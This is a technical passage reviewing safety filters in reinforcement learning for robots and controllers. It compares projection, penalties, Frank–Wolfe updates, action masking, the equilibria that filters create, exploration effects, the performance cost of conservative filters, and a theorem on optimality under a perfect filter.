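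Both remedies improved the policy design on every task, but which one worked better depended on where the best actions lay. In the navigation task, an obstacle always stands between the robot and its goal, so the best safe action usually lies on the boundary. The per-sample loss did better there because it stops moving the policy once it reaches the boundary. In the balancing tasks, the safest states also earn the most reward, and the penalty critic did better because it can move the policy into the interior.

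In statistical tests, at least one improved version of the policy design always matched or beat the environment design with a reward penalty. This comparison somewhat favours the policy design, which had two remedies instead of one. Markgraf and colleagues also chose the best weight for each method by its test return, which makes all the remedies look better than they would with a weight fixed in advance. Results varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 20 points in most of the navigation experiments.

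The results for A2C apply to both designs, since they are equivalent.

| Task | No remedy | Reward penalty | Per-sample loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −177.1 | −24.6 | −7.1 |
| Quadrotor | −66.1 | −50.3 | −58.6 |
| Navigation | −19.5 | −22.0 | −24.8 |
| Energy | −14.1 | −13.4 | – |

On the pendulum, A2C needed 170 interventions per episode without a remedy, and about one or fewer with a reward penalty at either of the two smaller weights. Markgraf and colleagues write that penalty-based methods usually beat the per-sample loss for stochastic policies, but the pendulum is a large exception. In the navigation task, every remedy made the agent worse.

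The energy results for A2C need checking. The appendix gives exactly the same per-sample figures for A2C as for TD3, which suggests a copying error, so the table omits that entry. The appendix also gives different A2C figures for the reward penalty and the penalty critic, although the two should be equivalent for A2C and are identical in the other three tasks.

The policy design takes much longer to train because it requires differentiating the projection for every state in a batch. With TD3, training took 3.6 times as long as in the environment design for navigation, 6 times as long for the pendulum, and about 12 times as long for the quadrotor and the energy task. The slowdown was smallest for navigation because its filter only checks whether an action lies in a given set, while the filters in the other tasks check that all possible next states lie in a safe set. Markgraf and colleagues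 expect newer solvers to narrow the gap.

### When a penalty does harm

In principle, a perfect deterministic policy incurs no penalty for corrections, because it can propose the best boundary action exactly and leave the filter nothing to correct. Real policies miss that action slightly, either because the algorithm adds exploration noise or because the network cannot follow a boundary that moves with the state. The penalty then applies to errors that cross the boundary but not to errors that stay inside it.

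Suppose the reward rises by 1 for each unit of $u_1$, the limit is again 1, and the proposed values have a standard deviation of 0.5 around their mean. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the best mean is about 1.22, which the filter corrects to the best safe value, 1, if the agent later acts without noise. With a weight of 2, the best mean is about 0.89, so the policy stays below the limit even after the noise is removed. A penalty therefore pushes the policy away from a good boundary action when the weight is large compared with what the agent gains by reaching the boundary, and more noise makes this worse.

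The energy task shows this pattern. With TD3 and no penalty, the filter intervened about 17 times per episode and the return was −16.1. With a penalty weight of 1, the filter never intervened, but the return fell to −23.1 because the agent had learned to avoid corrections by accepting less comfort or higher electricity costs. On the pendulum, the trained agent needed almost no interventions even without a penalty, and adding one with a weight of 2 lowered its return from −11.5 to −45.5.

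In the navigation task, a strong penalty increased the number of interventions. For TD3, interventions rose from 84 per episode without a penalty to 97 with a weight of 2, while the return fell from −34.2 to −48.1. For A2C, they rose from 57 to 100 with a weight of 1. One possible reason is that a squared penalty is almost zero for tiny corrections, so an agent that no longer makes progress can stay at the boundary and receive a small correction at every step. The number of interventions is therefore a poor measure of how far the policy's proposed actions lie from the safe set.

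### Frank–Wolfe updates

Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*, avoid the problem without a penalty. They compare the projection to a rectified linear unit, a standard network component that outputs zero for every negative input and passes no gradient back in that range. Their method never differentiates the projection. Instead, it uses the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, an optimisation method that stays inside the permitted set, to find a better safe action for each state. It then trains the policy to imitate that action:

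1. Project the proposed action onto the safe set and calculate the critic's gradient there.
2. Find the safe action $c$ that lies furthest in the direction of this gradient.
3. Form a reference action by moving a small fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the projected action to $c$.
4. Change the policy's weights to reduce the squared distance between its proposed action and the reference.

In the first example, suppose both components must lie between −1 and 1. The projected action is $(1, 0.5)$ and the gradient is $(-0.8, -0.6)$, so $c$ is the corner $(-1, -1)$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the reference action is $(0.9, 0.425)$. Training now pulls $u_1$ from 3 towards 0.9 with a slope of $2(3 - 0.9) = 4.2$. If the best value of $u_1$ were 2, the reference would have $u_1 = 1$, and training would pull the policy to the boundary but not past it. The method does not have to balance a penalty weight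 against the reward.

Lin and colleagues prove that a version of their method for finite numbers of states converges to a stationary point, but they have no such proof for the version with neural networks. They tested the neural network version with five random seeds against three variants of DDPG, which used projection, a reward penalty and OptLayer, a differentiable layer. On HalfCheetah with a limit on total motor power, their method reached a return of 6,513, compared with 2,747 for projection, 3,065 for the penalty and 1,399 for OptLayer. Only 3% of the actions their method proposed broke the limit. On a task that distributes bicycles among five stations, OptLayer barely learned, and its measured gradients were close to zero before the layer but not after it.

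However, both the projection baseline and the version with the penalty used the mixed design in these tests. Kasaura and colleagues repeated two of the tasks in a benchmark of 13 algorithms on four simulated robots, with ten seeds for each setting. The table shows average rewards for four versions of TD3 under limits on torque or power. The penalty here grows with the size of the constraint violation.

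| Task | Mixed design | Environment design | With penalty | Frank–Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm, torque limit | −4.7 | 17.8 | 19.7 | 19.7 |
| HalfCheetah, power limit | 6,062 | 8,255 | 8,475 | 6,213 |
| Hopper, two limits | 987 | 3,179 | 3,261 | 1,785 |
| Walker, two limits | 856 | 3,959 | 4,102 | 3,408 |

The mixed design did worst in every row. Frank–Wolfe updates were among the best on the arm, but on the running robots they did no better than the simple environment design, and they took considerably more computation with large training batches. Differentiable layers did not clearly beat the environment design. Kasaura and colleagues recommend starting with SAC in the environment design, with or without a penalty, because both versions were among the best three algorithms in most settings. All their constraints were known limits on what the motors may do, so the results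 may carry over less well to collision-avoidance filters, where the safe actions can change quickly as the robot approaches an obstacle.

### Mappings that keep some of the gradient

The filter can use a safe action other than the closest one if the policy can learn to compensate. For example, α-projection moves an unsafe proposal towards a point in the middle of the safe set until it reaches the boundary. If that point is the origin and both components must lie between −1 and 1, the proposal $(3, 0.5)$ becomes $(1, 0.17)$. Unsafe proposals in different directions from the middle now lead to different executed actions, but those on the same ray still lead to the same action, so some aliasing remains. With TD3, α-projection scored 9,165 on HalfCheetah under the power limit, higher than any other TD3 version in Kasaura and colleagues' main tests.

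The paper's own proposal, radial squashing, compresses all actions smoothly into the safe set, so the gradient never becomes exactly zero, though it can become very small. For the proposed action $(3, 0.5)$, the slope along the ray is only about 1% of its value at the centre. The mapping also changes actions that were already safe, whereas a filter intervenes only when necessary. Radial squashing worked well on many of the tasks, but with SAC it did poorly on the arm under two of the torque limits.

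*SAGE* (2026), a method for robots that work alongside people, softens the projection during training by replacing the strict constraint with a penalty of strength $\kappa$. For a single constraint, this scales the gradient across the boundary by $1/(1+\kappa)$ instead of removing it. In the first example with $\kappa = 9$, the softened projection turns $u_1 = 3$ into 1.2 and keeps a tenth of that gradient. As $\kappa$ rises during training, the softened result approaches the strict one and the remaining gradient shrinks.

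A filter with slack keeps some of the gradient as a side effect. The filter in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) solves a quadratic program with one constraint, $b^{\top}u + \sigma \xi \ge c$. Here $\sigma$ measures how uncertain the safety critic is, and the slack $\xi$ adds $\lambda \xi^2$ to the objective. The closed-form solution preserves a share

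$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \lambda \lVert b \rVert^2}$$

of the gradient across the boundary. With $\sigma = 1$, $\lVert b \rVert = 1$ and $\lambda = 9$, this is again a tenth. But the executed action then also falls short of the constraint by a tenth of the original violation. Unlike the softened projection in *SAGE*, which serves only for training, this filter relaxes the constraint on the action that the machine executes, and it does so most where its safety estimate is least reliable.

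## Which states and actions a filtered agent explores

A filter also determines what data the agent collects. The agent learns only from transitions that executed actions produce, so its data never include states reachable only through forbidden actions. Actions at the limit of what the filter allows appear far more often than the policy's randomness alone would produce.

### Exploration noise at a limit

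Suppose an action has one component, the filter caps it at 1, and the agent draws its proposals from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the mean is 0.8, 25% of the proposals exceed the cap, and projection moves them all to 1. If the mean is 1.3, 84% of the executed actions equal 1. The executed actions then have a standard deviation of only 0.08, about a quarter of the intended 0.3, and the agent tries an action below 0.7 in 2% of steps, compared with 37% when the mean is 0.8.

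Gros and colleagues describe the resulting distribution as "Dirac-like", after the distribution that puts all its probability on a single point. When the action has several dimensions, projecting onto a flat boundary removes the noise across the boundary but keeps the noise along it. At a corner, projection can remove both. If two independent components each have a mean of 1.3 and a cap of 1, 71% of the executed actions are exactly $(1, 1)$.

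The filter also makes the visited states less varied. When a barrier filter corrects the acceleration of the car approaching the wall, the executed action satisfies $\dot h = -\alpha h$ exactly. A policy that proposes 1 m/s² therefore produces the same approach to the wall as one that proposes 2 m/s², and exploration noise has no effect while the proposed accelerations stay above the limit. The agent repeats one braking curve and learns little about braking earlier.

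An agent whose proposals have drifted outwards will rarely try actions well inside the safe set. This is a problem if the best action is among them, but not if it lies at the limit.

### Corrections that spread actions inside the safe set

Other corrections besides projection also keep every executed action safe. The table compares five corrections for the same two distributions of proposals, assuming the safe actions run from −1 to 1 and the actuator's full range is −3 to 3. Each entry gives the average executed action, with the standard deviation in brackets.

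| Correction | Proposals with mean 0.8 | Proposals with mean 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | 0.75 (0.24) | 0.98 (0.08) |
| Resampling | 0.67 (0.22) | 0.84 (0.13) |
| Random replacement | 0.50 (0.45) | 0.13 (0.61) |
| Radial squashing | 0.63 (0.18) | 0.84 (0.09) |
| Scaling the whole range | 0.27 (0.10) | 0.43 (0.10) |

Resampling draws new proposals until one is safe. This keeps the shape of the distribution inside the safe set, but it becomes slow as the mean moves outwards. The filter has to check every draw, and each action takes about six draws at a mean of 1.3 and more than 2,000 at a mean of 2.

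Random replacement swaps each unsafe proposal for an action drawn uniformly from the safe set. It explores most widely, but the average executed action of 0.13 has little to do with what the policy proposed. A policy that needs to stay near the limit can do so reliably only if its proposals are already safe.

The radial squashing of Kasaura and colleagues maps a proposal $a$ to

$$c + \tanh\!\left(\frac{\lVert a - c\rVert}{\lVert b - c\rVert}\right)(b - c) ,$$

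where $c$ is the centre of the safe set and $b$ is the point where the ray from $c$ through $a$ meets the boundary. No finite proposal reaches the boundary itself. To execute 0.995 in the example, the policy has to propose 3, and at that point a noise level of 0.3 shrinks to 0.003. The agent almost stops exploring as it approaches the limit, much as it does under projection.

Scaling compresses the actuator's full range evenly into the safe range. Here it divides every action by three, so the noise is the same everywhere and the policy can still reach the limit. Like radial squashing, it also changes proposed actions that were already safe.

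The choice of correction matters particularly for soft actor-critic, which rewards the policy for the entropy of its actions, a measure of how random they are. If the filter is part of the environment, the algorithm measures the entropy of the proposals, so a policy with a mean of 1.3 earns the full reward for noise that the filter mostly removes. Measuring the entropy of the executed actions is difficult because projected actions have no ordinary probability density. Kasaura and colleagues therefore doubt that the algorithm can include nearest-point projection in its policy. For α-projection, which moves unsafe proposals towards the centre only until they reach the boundary, they add one entropy for the interior and another for the boundary. They weight the two equally, which they acknowledge is arbitrary.

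The extra work brought little benefit in their 2023 benchmark. On HalfCheetah with a power limit, soft actor-critic with α-projection reached a reward of 9,646. When the projection was part of the environment instead, soft actor-critic reached 9,448, or 9,973 with an added penalty for unsafe proposals. With radial squashing, it reached only 7,904.

### Continuous action masking

With masking, the agent chooses only among safe actions. In the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, masking worked only when the safe actions were described by intervals, with a separate lower and upper limit for each action component. Intervals fit badly when the components depend on each other. For example, a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane has two rotors. The sum of their thrusts lifts it and the difference turns it, so the safe actions often form a narrow diagonal strip.

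Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, extended masking to convex sets of any shape. They proposed three masks:

- The ray mask scales each action along its ray from the centre of the safe set, so that the boundary of the full action range lands on the boundary of the safe set. The last row of the previous table is a one-dimensional example.
- The generator mask describes the safe set as $c + G\beta$, where $c$ is the centre, the columns of the matrix $G$ are direction vectors, and every entry of $\beta$ lies between −1 and 1. The policy chooses $\beta$ instead of the action.
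- The distributional mask sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero and samples from what remains. This gives the same distribution as resampling, without drawing unsafe actions.

The generator mask stretches exploration noise to match the shape of the safe set. Suppose the columns of $G$ are $(1, 1)$ and $(0.1, -0.1)$, so the safe set is a narrow diagonal strip. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each entry of $\beta$ then has a standard deviation of 0.42 along the strip and 0.04 across it. The agent can explore the whole length of the strip without leaving it.

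The distributional mask samples actions by a random walk. From the current point, it picks a random direction, draws a new point along that direction within the safe set, and repeats this $N^3$ times for an action with $N$ components. The mask's exact gradient also contains a term for the total probability of the safe actions. Stolz and colleagues treat this total as a constant because they cannot compute its gradient for their sets, and they suspect that this slows learning. In the one-dimensional example with a mean of 1.3, omitting the term makes the derivative of the log-probability average −5.1 instead of zero. This distorts the updates in the same way as evaluating the derivative at projected actions.

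Stolz and colleagues tested the masks with PPO and ten random seeds on four simulated tasks. For the first three tasks, they computed the safe actions from the dynamics. For the walking robot, they imposed a fixed limit on total motor power and ended the episode whenever an uncorrected agent exceeded it. The table gives the average return of the trained agents.

| | Point robot and obstacle | Quadrotor in a plane | Quadrotor in 3D | Walker |
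|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions allowed | 70% | 28% | 25% | 8% |
| No correction | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Random replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | – |

The masks clearly beat random replacement for the point robot and the walker, but not for the quadrotors. Stolz and colleagues suggest, from the first three tasks, that masking does better when the safe set is not too small. The walker does not fit this pattern, since it has the smallest allowed set and the widest gap between masking and replacement. One difference is that an untrained walker breaks the power limit with more than 92% of its actions. Replacement therefore makes it move almost entirely at random, and it cannot learn to walk that way. The quadrotor scores are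 useful only for ranking the methods, because the published reward formula cannot produce negative values.

The generator mask was poorly suited to the walker. Approximating the round power limit took 36 direction vectors, so the policy had to choose 36 numbers to control six motors. In early experiments with 12 vectors and a smaller allowed set, the generator mask did better than the ray mask. The ray mask took 2.7 times as long as PPO without a correction, and the generator mask took 1.6 times as long. The distributional mask was about 170 times slower than PPO, so Stolz and colleagues left it out of this task.

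Masking with these methods needs a convex safe set with a known centre, so it cannot be used when the safe actions fall into separate groups, such as swerving left or right. Stolz and colleagues' results show that masking can beat random replacement. They did not include projection among their methods, so their results do not show whether masking explores better than a filter that makes the smallest correction.

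### How a filter can trap a robot

Spreading actions inside the safe set does not guarantee that the agent reaches new states. For example, suppose a robot sets its own velocity, and its policy always proposes −0.25 times the robot's position, measured in metres from the goal, so at 4 m it proposes moving straight towards the goal at 1 m/s. A round obstacle with a radius of 1 m is centred 3 m from the goal. The robot starts on the far side of the obstacle from the goal, exactly in line with both.

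With $h = \rho^2 - 1$, where $\rho$ is the distance to the obstacle's centre, the barrier condition limits the speed towards the obstacle to

$$\frac{\alpha\,(\rho^2 - 1)}{2\rho} .$$

For $\alpha = 1$ this speed is 0.75 m/s when the robot is 1 m from the edge, about 0.1 m/s at 10 cm, 0.01 m/s at 1 cm, and zero at the edge. The proposed velocity has no sideways component, so the corrected velocity at the edge is also zero. The robot stays safe indefinitely but never reaches the goal.

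An undesired equilibrium is a state away from the goal where the filtered system stands still. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier results showing that a filter can add several of these, even if the unfiltered controller reaches the goal from every starting point. The filter can also make the system repeat a closed loop forever (a limit cycle) or drift away without bound. The number of undesired equilibria, and whether they attract nearby states, depends on the controller and the barrier function.

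Tuning cannot remove every equilibrium in the example. With a linear controller and one round obstacle, the best possible outcome is a single unstable equilibrium, which the robot leaves after the slightest disturbance. This limit is topological, because the obstacle makes a hole in the safe set. The robot passes the obstacle on the left from some starting points and on the right from others. If the controller varies continuously with the state, there must be a starting point in between from which the robot passes on neither side.

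### What sideways noise cures

The equilibrium in the example is unstable. If the robot touches the obstacle at an angle $\varphi$ from the line through the goal and the obstacle's centre, the correction leaves the sideways part of its velocity unchanged, which increases $\varphi$ at a rate of $0.75 \sin\varphi$ per second. An offset of 1 mm takes about nine seconds to grow to almost a metre, and the robot then slides round the obstacle. Ordinary exploration noise is enough to start this motion, because projection does not reduce noise along the obstacle's edge.

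Noise is much less effective when the equilibrium is stable. Suppose the policy corrects sideways offsets with a factor of 1.5 instead of 0.25. Away from the obstacle this looks like good control, since the robot lines up with the goal and then approaches it. Near the obstacle, the same correction pulls the robot directly behind it. From anywhere within 53° of the line, the robot now slides back along the edge to the point where it gets stuck.

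To escape, the agent has to move about 0.8 m off the line. Sideways noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s, redrawn every 0.1 s, typically shifts it by only 0.1 m before the policy pulls it back, so in practice it never escapes. A steady sideways velocity of 0.25 m/s would free it in about eleven seconds. Escape therefore depends more on how long the noise keeps its direction than on how strong it is.

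Training can get stuck in the same place, because the replay buffer fills with nearly identical transitions while the robot stands at the obstacle. Passing on the left and passing on the right are also equally good from a point on the line, so an accurate critic has no sideways slope there, even though standing still is the worst choice. The agent must go round the obstacle at least once before its data can show that doing so earns more reward.

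### Training the controller and the filter together

Chen and colleagues (April 2026) train the controller with the filter in the loop so that stable traps disappear. Their method adjusts the controller's gains, the constant $\alpha$, and a weighting matrix that determines how the filter measures the size of a correction.

The weighting matrix matters because it changes the direction of the correction. An ordinary filter pushes the robot straight away from the obstacle. With a matrix $G$ in the objective, $\tfrac12 (u - u_{\text{prop}})^{\top} G\,(u - u_{\text{prop}})$, it pushes along $G^{-1}\nabla h$ instead. Let

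$$G^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At the point where the robot in the first example got stuck, the filter now turns the proposed velocity $(-1, 0)$ into $(0, 0.5)$, so the robot slides along the edge at 0.5 m/s. The equilibrium still exists, but it has moved about 31° around the obstacle.

Each training step has three parts:

1. The computer simulates the filtered system from a batch of random starting points, 512 in the experiments.
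2. It adds the squared distance from the goal at the end of each run to a smaller cost for the distance along the way.
3. It differentiates this total through the closed-form filter and updates the parameters, while keeping the unfiltered controller stable.

A robot stuck at an obstacle does poorly on the training objective, so training favours parameters that avoid stable traps. When there are several obstacles, the method merges their barrier functions into one smooth function that is never larger than the smallest of them. The filter then has a single constraint and keeps its closed form, but the safe set is slightly smaller.

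Chen and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks with a point robot that sets its own velocity. Inside a disc with no obstacle, the initial filter created two undesired equilibria on the edge, one of them stable, and none was visible after training. With one round obstacle, training replaced a stable equilibrium with what appeared to be a single unstable one, which is the best possible result. With five elliptical obstacles in a box, the initial system had three stable equilibria and one unstable one. After training, only unstable equilibria remained, and every sampled run reached the goal.

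The proof covers the stability of the unfiltered controller during training, but does not guarantee that stable equilibria of the filtered system will disappear. The experiments use linear controllers and a robot without momentum, and the method needs an exact model to differentiate through the simulated runs. Chen and colleagues plan to extend it to nonlinear systems and controllers. A reinforcement learning agent with a neural network policy could also get stuck at such equilibria, but these experiments do not show how often it would, or whether ordinary training would remove them.

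### Novelty bonuses and aliased actions

Exploration with random noise is undirected. Many algorithms instead add a novelty bonus that rewards the agent for unfamiliar actions or states. One version bases the bonus on how often the agent has tried something. Another trains several models of the dynamics and gives a larger bonus where their predictions disagree. With a filter, the executed action can differ from the proposed one, so the designer must choose which to use when computing the bonus. The answer below is derived from how projection works, not from experiments.

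Suppose again that the safe actions run from −1 to 1 and the policy can propose anything up to 3. A counter divides the actions into bins of width 0.1 and gives a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the $n$th use of a bin. In one state, the agent proposes an action in each of the 20 bins between 1 and 3. If the counter uses proposed actions, the bonuses total 20, even though the machine has executed the same action 20 times and 19 of these trials have added no new action to the data. If the counter uses executed actions, the bonuses total 7.6, and each further repetition adds a smaller bonus.

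Aliasing can reward the agent for novel proposals that yield no new data, and the problem grows with the number of dimensions. With two components and a corner at $(1, 1)$, 400 bins of proposals lead to one executed action. The bonus also rewards the agent for proposing ever more extreme actions, which makes the agent more dependent on the filter. Models that take the proposed action as input have the same weakness, since their predictions can disagree about an untried proposal even when the filter would turn it into a familiar action.

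Storing both the proposed and executed actions and giving the bonus model the executed one fixes this problem. A bonus that depends only on the next state mostly avoids it, because the next state follows from the executed action. Neither bonus shows how to change an unsafe proposal, for the same reason that the policy's gradient vanishes outside the safe set.

### Regions behind the boundary

Even with a correctly computed bonus, the agent gathers data only up to the boundary, because the filter stops it there. If the bonus depends on a count of visited states, the boundary becomes less attractive each time the agent returns. An agent that plans with a learned model can keep trying to cross it if its simulated runs leave out the filter. The most rewarding plans then lead into the forbidden region, where the model is most uncertain. The filter blocks every such plan, so the uncertainty never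 falls and the agent tries again. Simulating the filter along with the dynamics prevents this.

If the safe set is fixed, the agent never learns about the region outside it. The filter is meant to keep the agent out of dangerous states, but if the set is too small, it also keeps the agent out of safe ones. Data from inside the set can help the agent reach those safe states only if the filter uses the data to shrink its error bounds and enlarge the set.

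As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, make this enlargement the goal of exploration. Their method does not correct actions. It restricts the choice of policies to those whose expected total cost stays within a budget even under the most pessimistic model that fits the data. It starts from a set of policies known to be safe and works in two phases:

1. In the expansion phase, the agent ignores the task and picks the permitted policy that is expected to visit the states and actions about which the model is most uncertain. The new data make the model more certain, so the pessimistic estimates fall and more policies qualify.
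2. In the second phase, the agent maximises the task reward among the permitted policies.

The machine executes the policy's actions without a filter, so proposed and executed actions are the same and the bonus always rewards data the agent actually collects. Under assumptions about the smoothness of the dynamics and the accuracy of the model's uncertainty, As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode's policy stays within the budget, although a single run can still fail. After a finite number of episodes, the agent also comes close to the best policy that this kind of expansion can reach.

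In simulations of a pendulum and a cart-pole, the method tested by As and colleagues incurred no safety costs over ten episodes of exploration. Without pessimism, it incurred costs but reached a higher reward. They then tested the method on navigation from camera images, with rewards only at the goal. In this test, safety did not count during the agent's first 200,000 steps. On all three tasks, the agent did far better than one that pursued only the task reward.

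Safety filters can lead to "arbitrarily bad exploration", according to As and colleagues, but their main experiments do not include a filter, so they do not measure how often this happens. The robot that stops behind an obstacle shows how it can happen.

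## How much performance a conservative filter costs

A filter that forbids safe actions can lower the reward that even a perfectly trained agent could earn. This loss is the difference in reward between the best policy that never fails and the best policy that the filter permits. An agent that is allowed to crash may earn more, for instance by cutting corners too closely, but that extra reward doesn't count toward the loss because any filter that keeps the machine safe would rule it out.

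### Sources of conservatism

If the safe set is smaller than the maximal one, the filter permanently bars the agent from some harmless states, for example by making the car keep twice its stopping distance. Error margins that shrink the set have the same effect.

A small $\alpha$ leaves the safe set unchanged but slows the approach to its edge. Suppose a robot sets its own velocity, has a top speed of 1 m/s, and must drive from 5 m away to within 5 cm of a shelf. If $h$ is the distance $d$ to the shelf, the barrier condition limits the robot's speed toward the shelf to $\alpha d$.

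| $\alpha$ (per second) | Distance at which the robot starts to slow down | Time to get within 5 cm |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 5.0 s |
| 1 | 1 m | 7.0 s |
| 0.5 | 2 m | 10.4 s |
| 0.2 | 5 m | 23.0 s |

The robot reaches its target with every value of $\alpha$, though it may take more than four times as long. If the engineer instead adds a 10 cm margin, so that $h = d - 0.1$, the robot never gets within 5 cm of the shelf and fails the task for every value of $\alpha$.

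A fallback policy can also brake harder than necessary. In the running example of *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023), picking the closest safe action instead gave smoother control with the same safe set.

The form of the constraint can also leave an actuator unused. In the quadrotor task of Yun and colleagues, the conventional filter had a much larger position error than the filters based on a fallback policy. Thrust appears in a lower-order derivative of the altitude than the rotation commands do, so the conventional filter's condition contained only thrust and left out the option of avoiding the ceiling by rotating.

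### A cost that jumps

The time lost to a cautious $\alpha$ grows gradually, but a larger margin can add no time at first and then add a lot. Suppose a robot 0.6 m wide has to reach a goal on the other side of a wall. The direct route goes through a 1 m gap and takes 6 seconds, and a detour takes 9 seconds. In the middle of the gap, the robot has 0.2 m of free space on each side.

With a margin of 0.15 m on each side, the robot needs a width of 0.9 m and can take the direct route, but a margin of 0.25 m raises the required width to 1.1 m and forces it to take the detour. The travel time stays at 6 seconds for margins up to 0.2 m and jumps to 9 seconds just above that. If the agent earns 100 points at the goal, discounted by a factor of 0.99 for every 0.1 s, the best possible return falls from 54.7 to 40.5, or to zero if there is no detour.

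Reducing the margin slightly, from 0.25 m to 0.22 m, therefore changes nothing, and an engineer might wrongly conclude that the margin does not matter. Several margins that are each reasonable can also add up to one that is too large. For example, an engineer might allow 8 cm for errors in the robot's estimated position, 7 cm for imprecise steering and 6 cm for controller delays. The total of 21 cm closes the gap, but the robot could pass if any one of the three were removed.

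The agent's learning curve does not show the problem, because an agent with the larger margin gets steadily better at the detour and then stops improving, just as it would if the detour were the best safe route. The filter has blocked every attempt to go through the gap, so the agent's data contain no trip through it.

### The theorem of Oh and colleagues

In a 2025 paper that appeared in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference in July 2026, Oh and colleagues prove that an ideal filter does not reduce performance in the long run. They model the task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. They then construct a second process that includes the filter.

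Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the action that the filter executes when the policy proposes $a$ in state $s$. A filter is perfect if, in every state $s$ of the maximal safe set $\Omega^*$, $\phi(s,a)$ is in the safe action set $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ for every proposed action $a$, and $\phi(s,a) = a$ whenever $a$ is already in that set.

The filtered process has the states of $\Omega^*$ and the same range of proposed actions as the original. Its transition probabilities and rewards are those of the executed action:

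$$P_\phi(s' \mid s,a) = P(s' \mid s, \phi(s,a)), \qquad r_\phi(s,a) = r(s, \phi(s,a)) .$$

This is the environment design. The theorem makes three claims about it:

1. **Safe learning.** Whatever policies the algorithm tries, the machine never leaves $\Omega^*$.
2. **Convergence.** If an algorithm converges on ordinary decision processes with fixed dynamics, discounting and bounded rewards, it also converges on the filtered process.
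3. **Optimality.** If a policy's expected return in the filtered process is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible from every state, then the same policy, executed through the same filter, is within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy that never fails.

The first claim follows from the definition of a control-invariant set, because training starts inside $\Omega^*$.

To support the second claim, Oh and colleagues note that the filtered process is itself an ordinary decision process. Because the filter is a fixed function, the filtered dynamics and rewards do not change over time, and a bounded reward stays bounded. The original convergence proof therefore applies with $P_\phi$ and $r_\phi$ in place of $P$ and $r$.

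The third claim rests on an equality between two maximisations. For any estimate $V$ of the states' values,

$$\sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \Big\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s, \phi(s,a)\big] \Big\} = \sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s,a\big] \Big\} ,$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the full range of actions and $\sup$ is the highest value that the expression reaches or approaches. The left side searches over all proposals and the right side over safe actions only. Both searches cover the same executed actions, since the filter turns every proposal into a safe action and leaves each safe action unchanged.

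When the car is 1.1 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, the policy can propose any acceleration from −2 to +2 m/s², but the filter changes anything above −0.98 to −0.98. The best result the policy can get with the filter is therefore the best result among accelerations from −2 to −0.98 m/s².

The optimal values of each process satisfy its own version of this equation, with $V(s)$ on the other side. Because the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, each equation has exactly one bounded solution. The two equations are the same, so the best achievable return from each state is the same in both processes. A learned policy also earns the same return in the filtered process as when the machine executes it through the filter, so the error $\varepsilon$ carries over unchanged.

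The proof does not depend on the distance between the proposed and executed actions, so a filter that switches to full braking can be as perfect as one that projects onto the nearest safe action, if it intervenes only when necessary. Excessive braking by the fallback policy therefore does not lower the best attainable return, because a good policy can propose the gentler safe action itself. It can still lower the return during training, when exploration noise repeatedly triggers the fallback.

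### What the theorem assumes

The strongest assumption is that the filter uses the maximal safe set. For systems with more than a few state variables, engineers have to approximate this set, so the optimality claim is no longer guaranteed.

If the filter uses a smaller control-invariant set, the same argument shows only that the agent can attain the best return among policies that stay inside that set. Yun and colleagues prove a result of this kind for their filter. If a filter permits at least one of the best safe policies, it doesn't lower the best return the agent can safely attain, even if it forbids many safe actions. For example, a 0.15 m margin keeps the robot from driving close to the edges of the gap but still allows the fastest route, through the middle. The number of forbidden actions is therefore a poor guide to the loss in performance, which depends on whether attaining the best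 safe return requires any of them.

The maximal safe set $\Omega^*$ must also contain at least one state. Oh and colleagues allow random dynamics, but they count an action as safe only if every possible next state is in $\Omega^*$, so the disturbance needs a firm bound. If an engineer models it with a normal distribution, it can be arbitrarily large, and the car has some chance of hitting the wall from any distance. $\Omega^*$ is then empty, and the theorem does not apply.

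Training has to start inside $\Omega^*$, because no policy can guarantee safety from outside it. Checking that the starting state is in the set is easy for a robot at rest in an open space but harder for a drone released in flight, particularly if the engineer has only an approximation of the set.

The convergence claim applies only to learning algorithms that already have a convergence guarantee. Oh et al. list Q-learning with a finite table of values and certain actor-critic methods as examples. Deep reinforcement learning with large neural networks generally has no such guarantee. The claim also requires suitable step sizes and enough exploration under the executed policy. A robot that stays stuck behind an obstacle does not explore enough, even if its filter is perfect.

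Finally, the filter must not change during training. A filter that narrows its error margins as data arrive changes the process the agent is learning about, so the convergence claim can apply only after the margins stop changing.

### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested the approach on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. The agent drives a small car by setting the torque of its two wheels. In the Goal task, it has to reach a fixed target without hitting four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it gets more reward for driving faster around a circle and staying closer to the circle's line, and it must not cross a surrounding wall. The agent observes 72 quantities in the first task and 40 in the second, which is far too many for a grid-based method.

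They built two filters from a fallback policy and safety value function learned in simulation:

- The value-based filter switches to the fallback policy when the learned value function rates the proposed action as unsafe.
- The rollout-based filter switches unless a simulation shows that the fallback policy could still stop the car safely within 100 steps.

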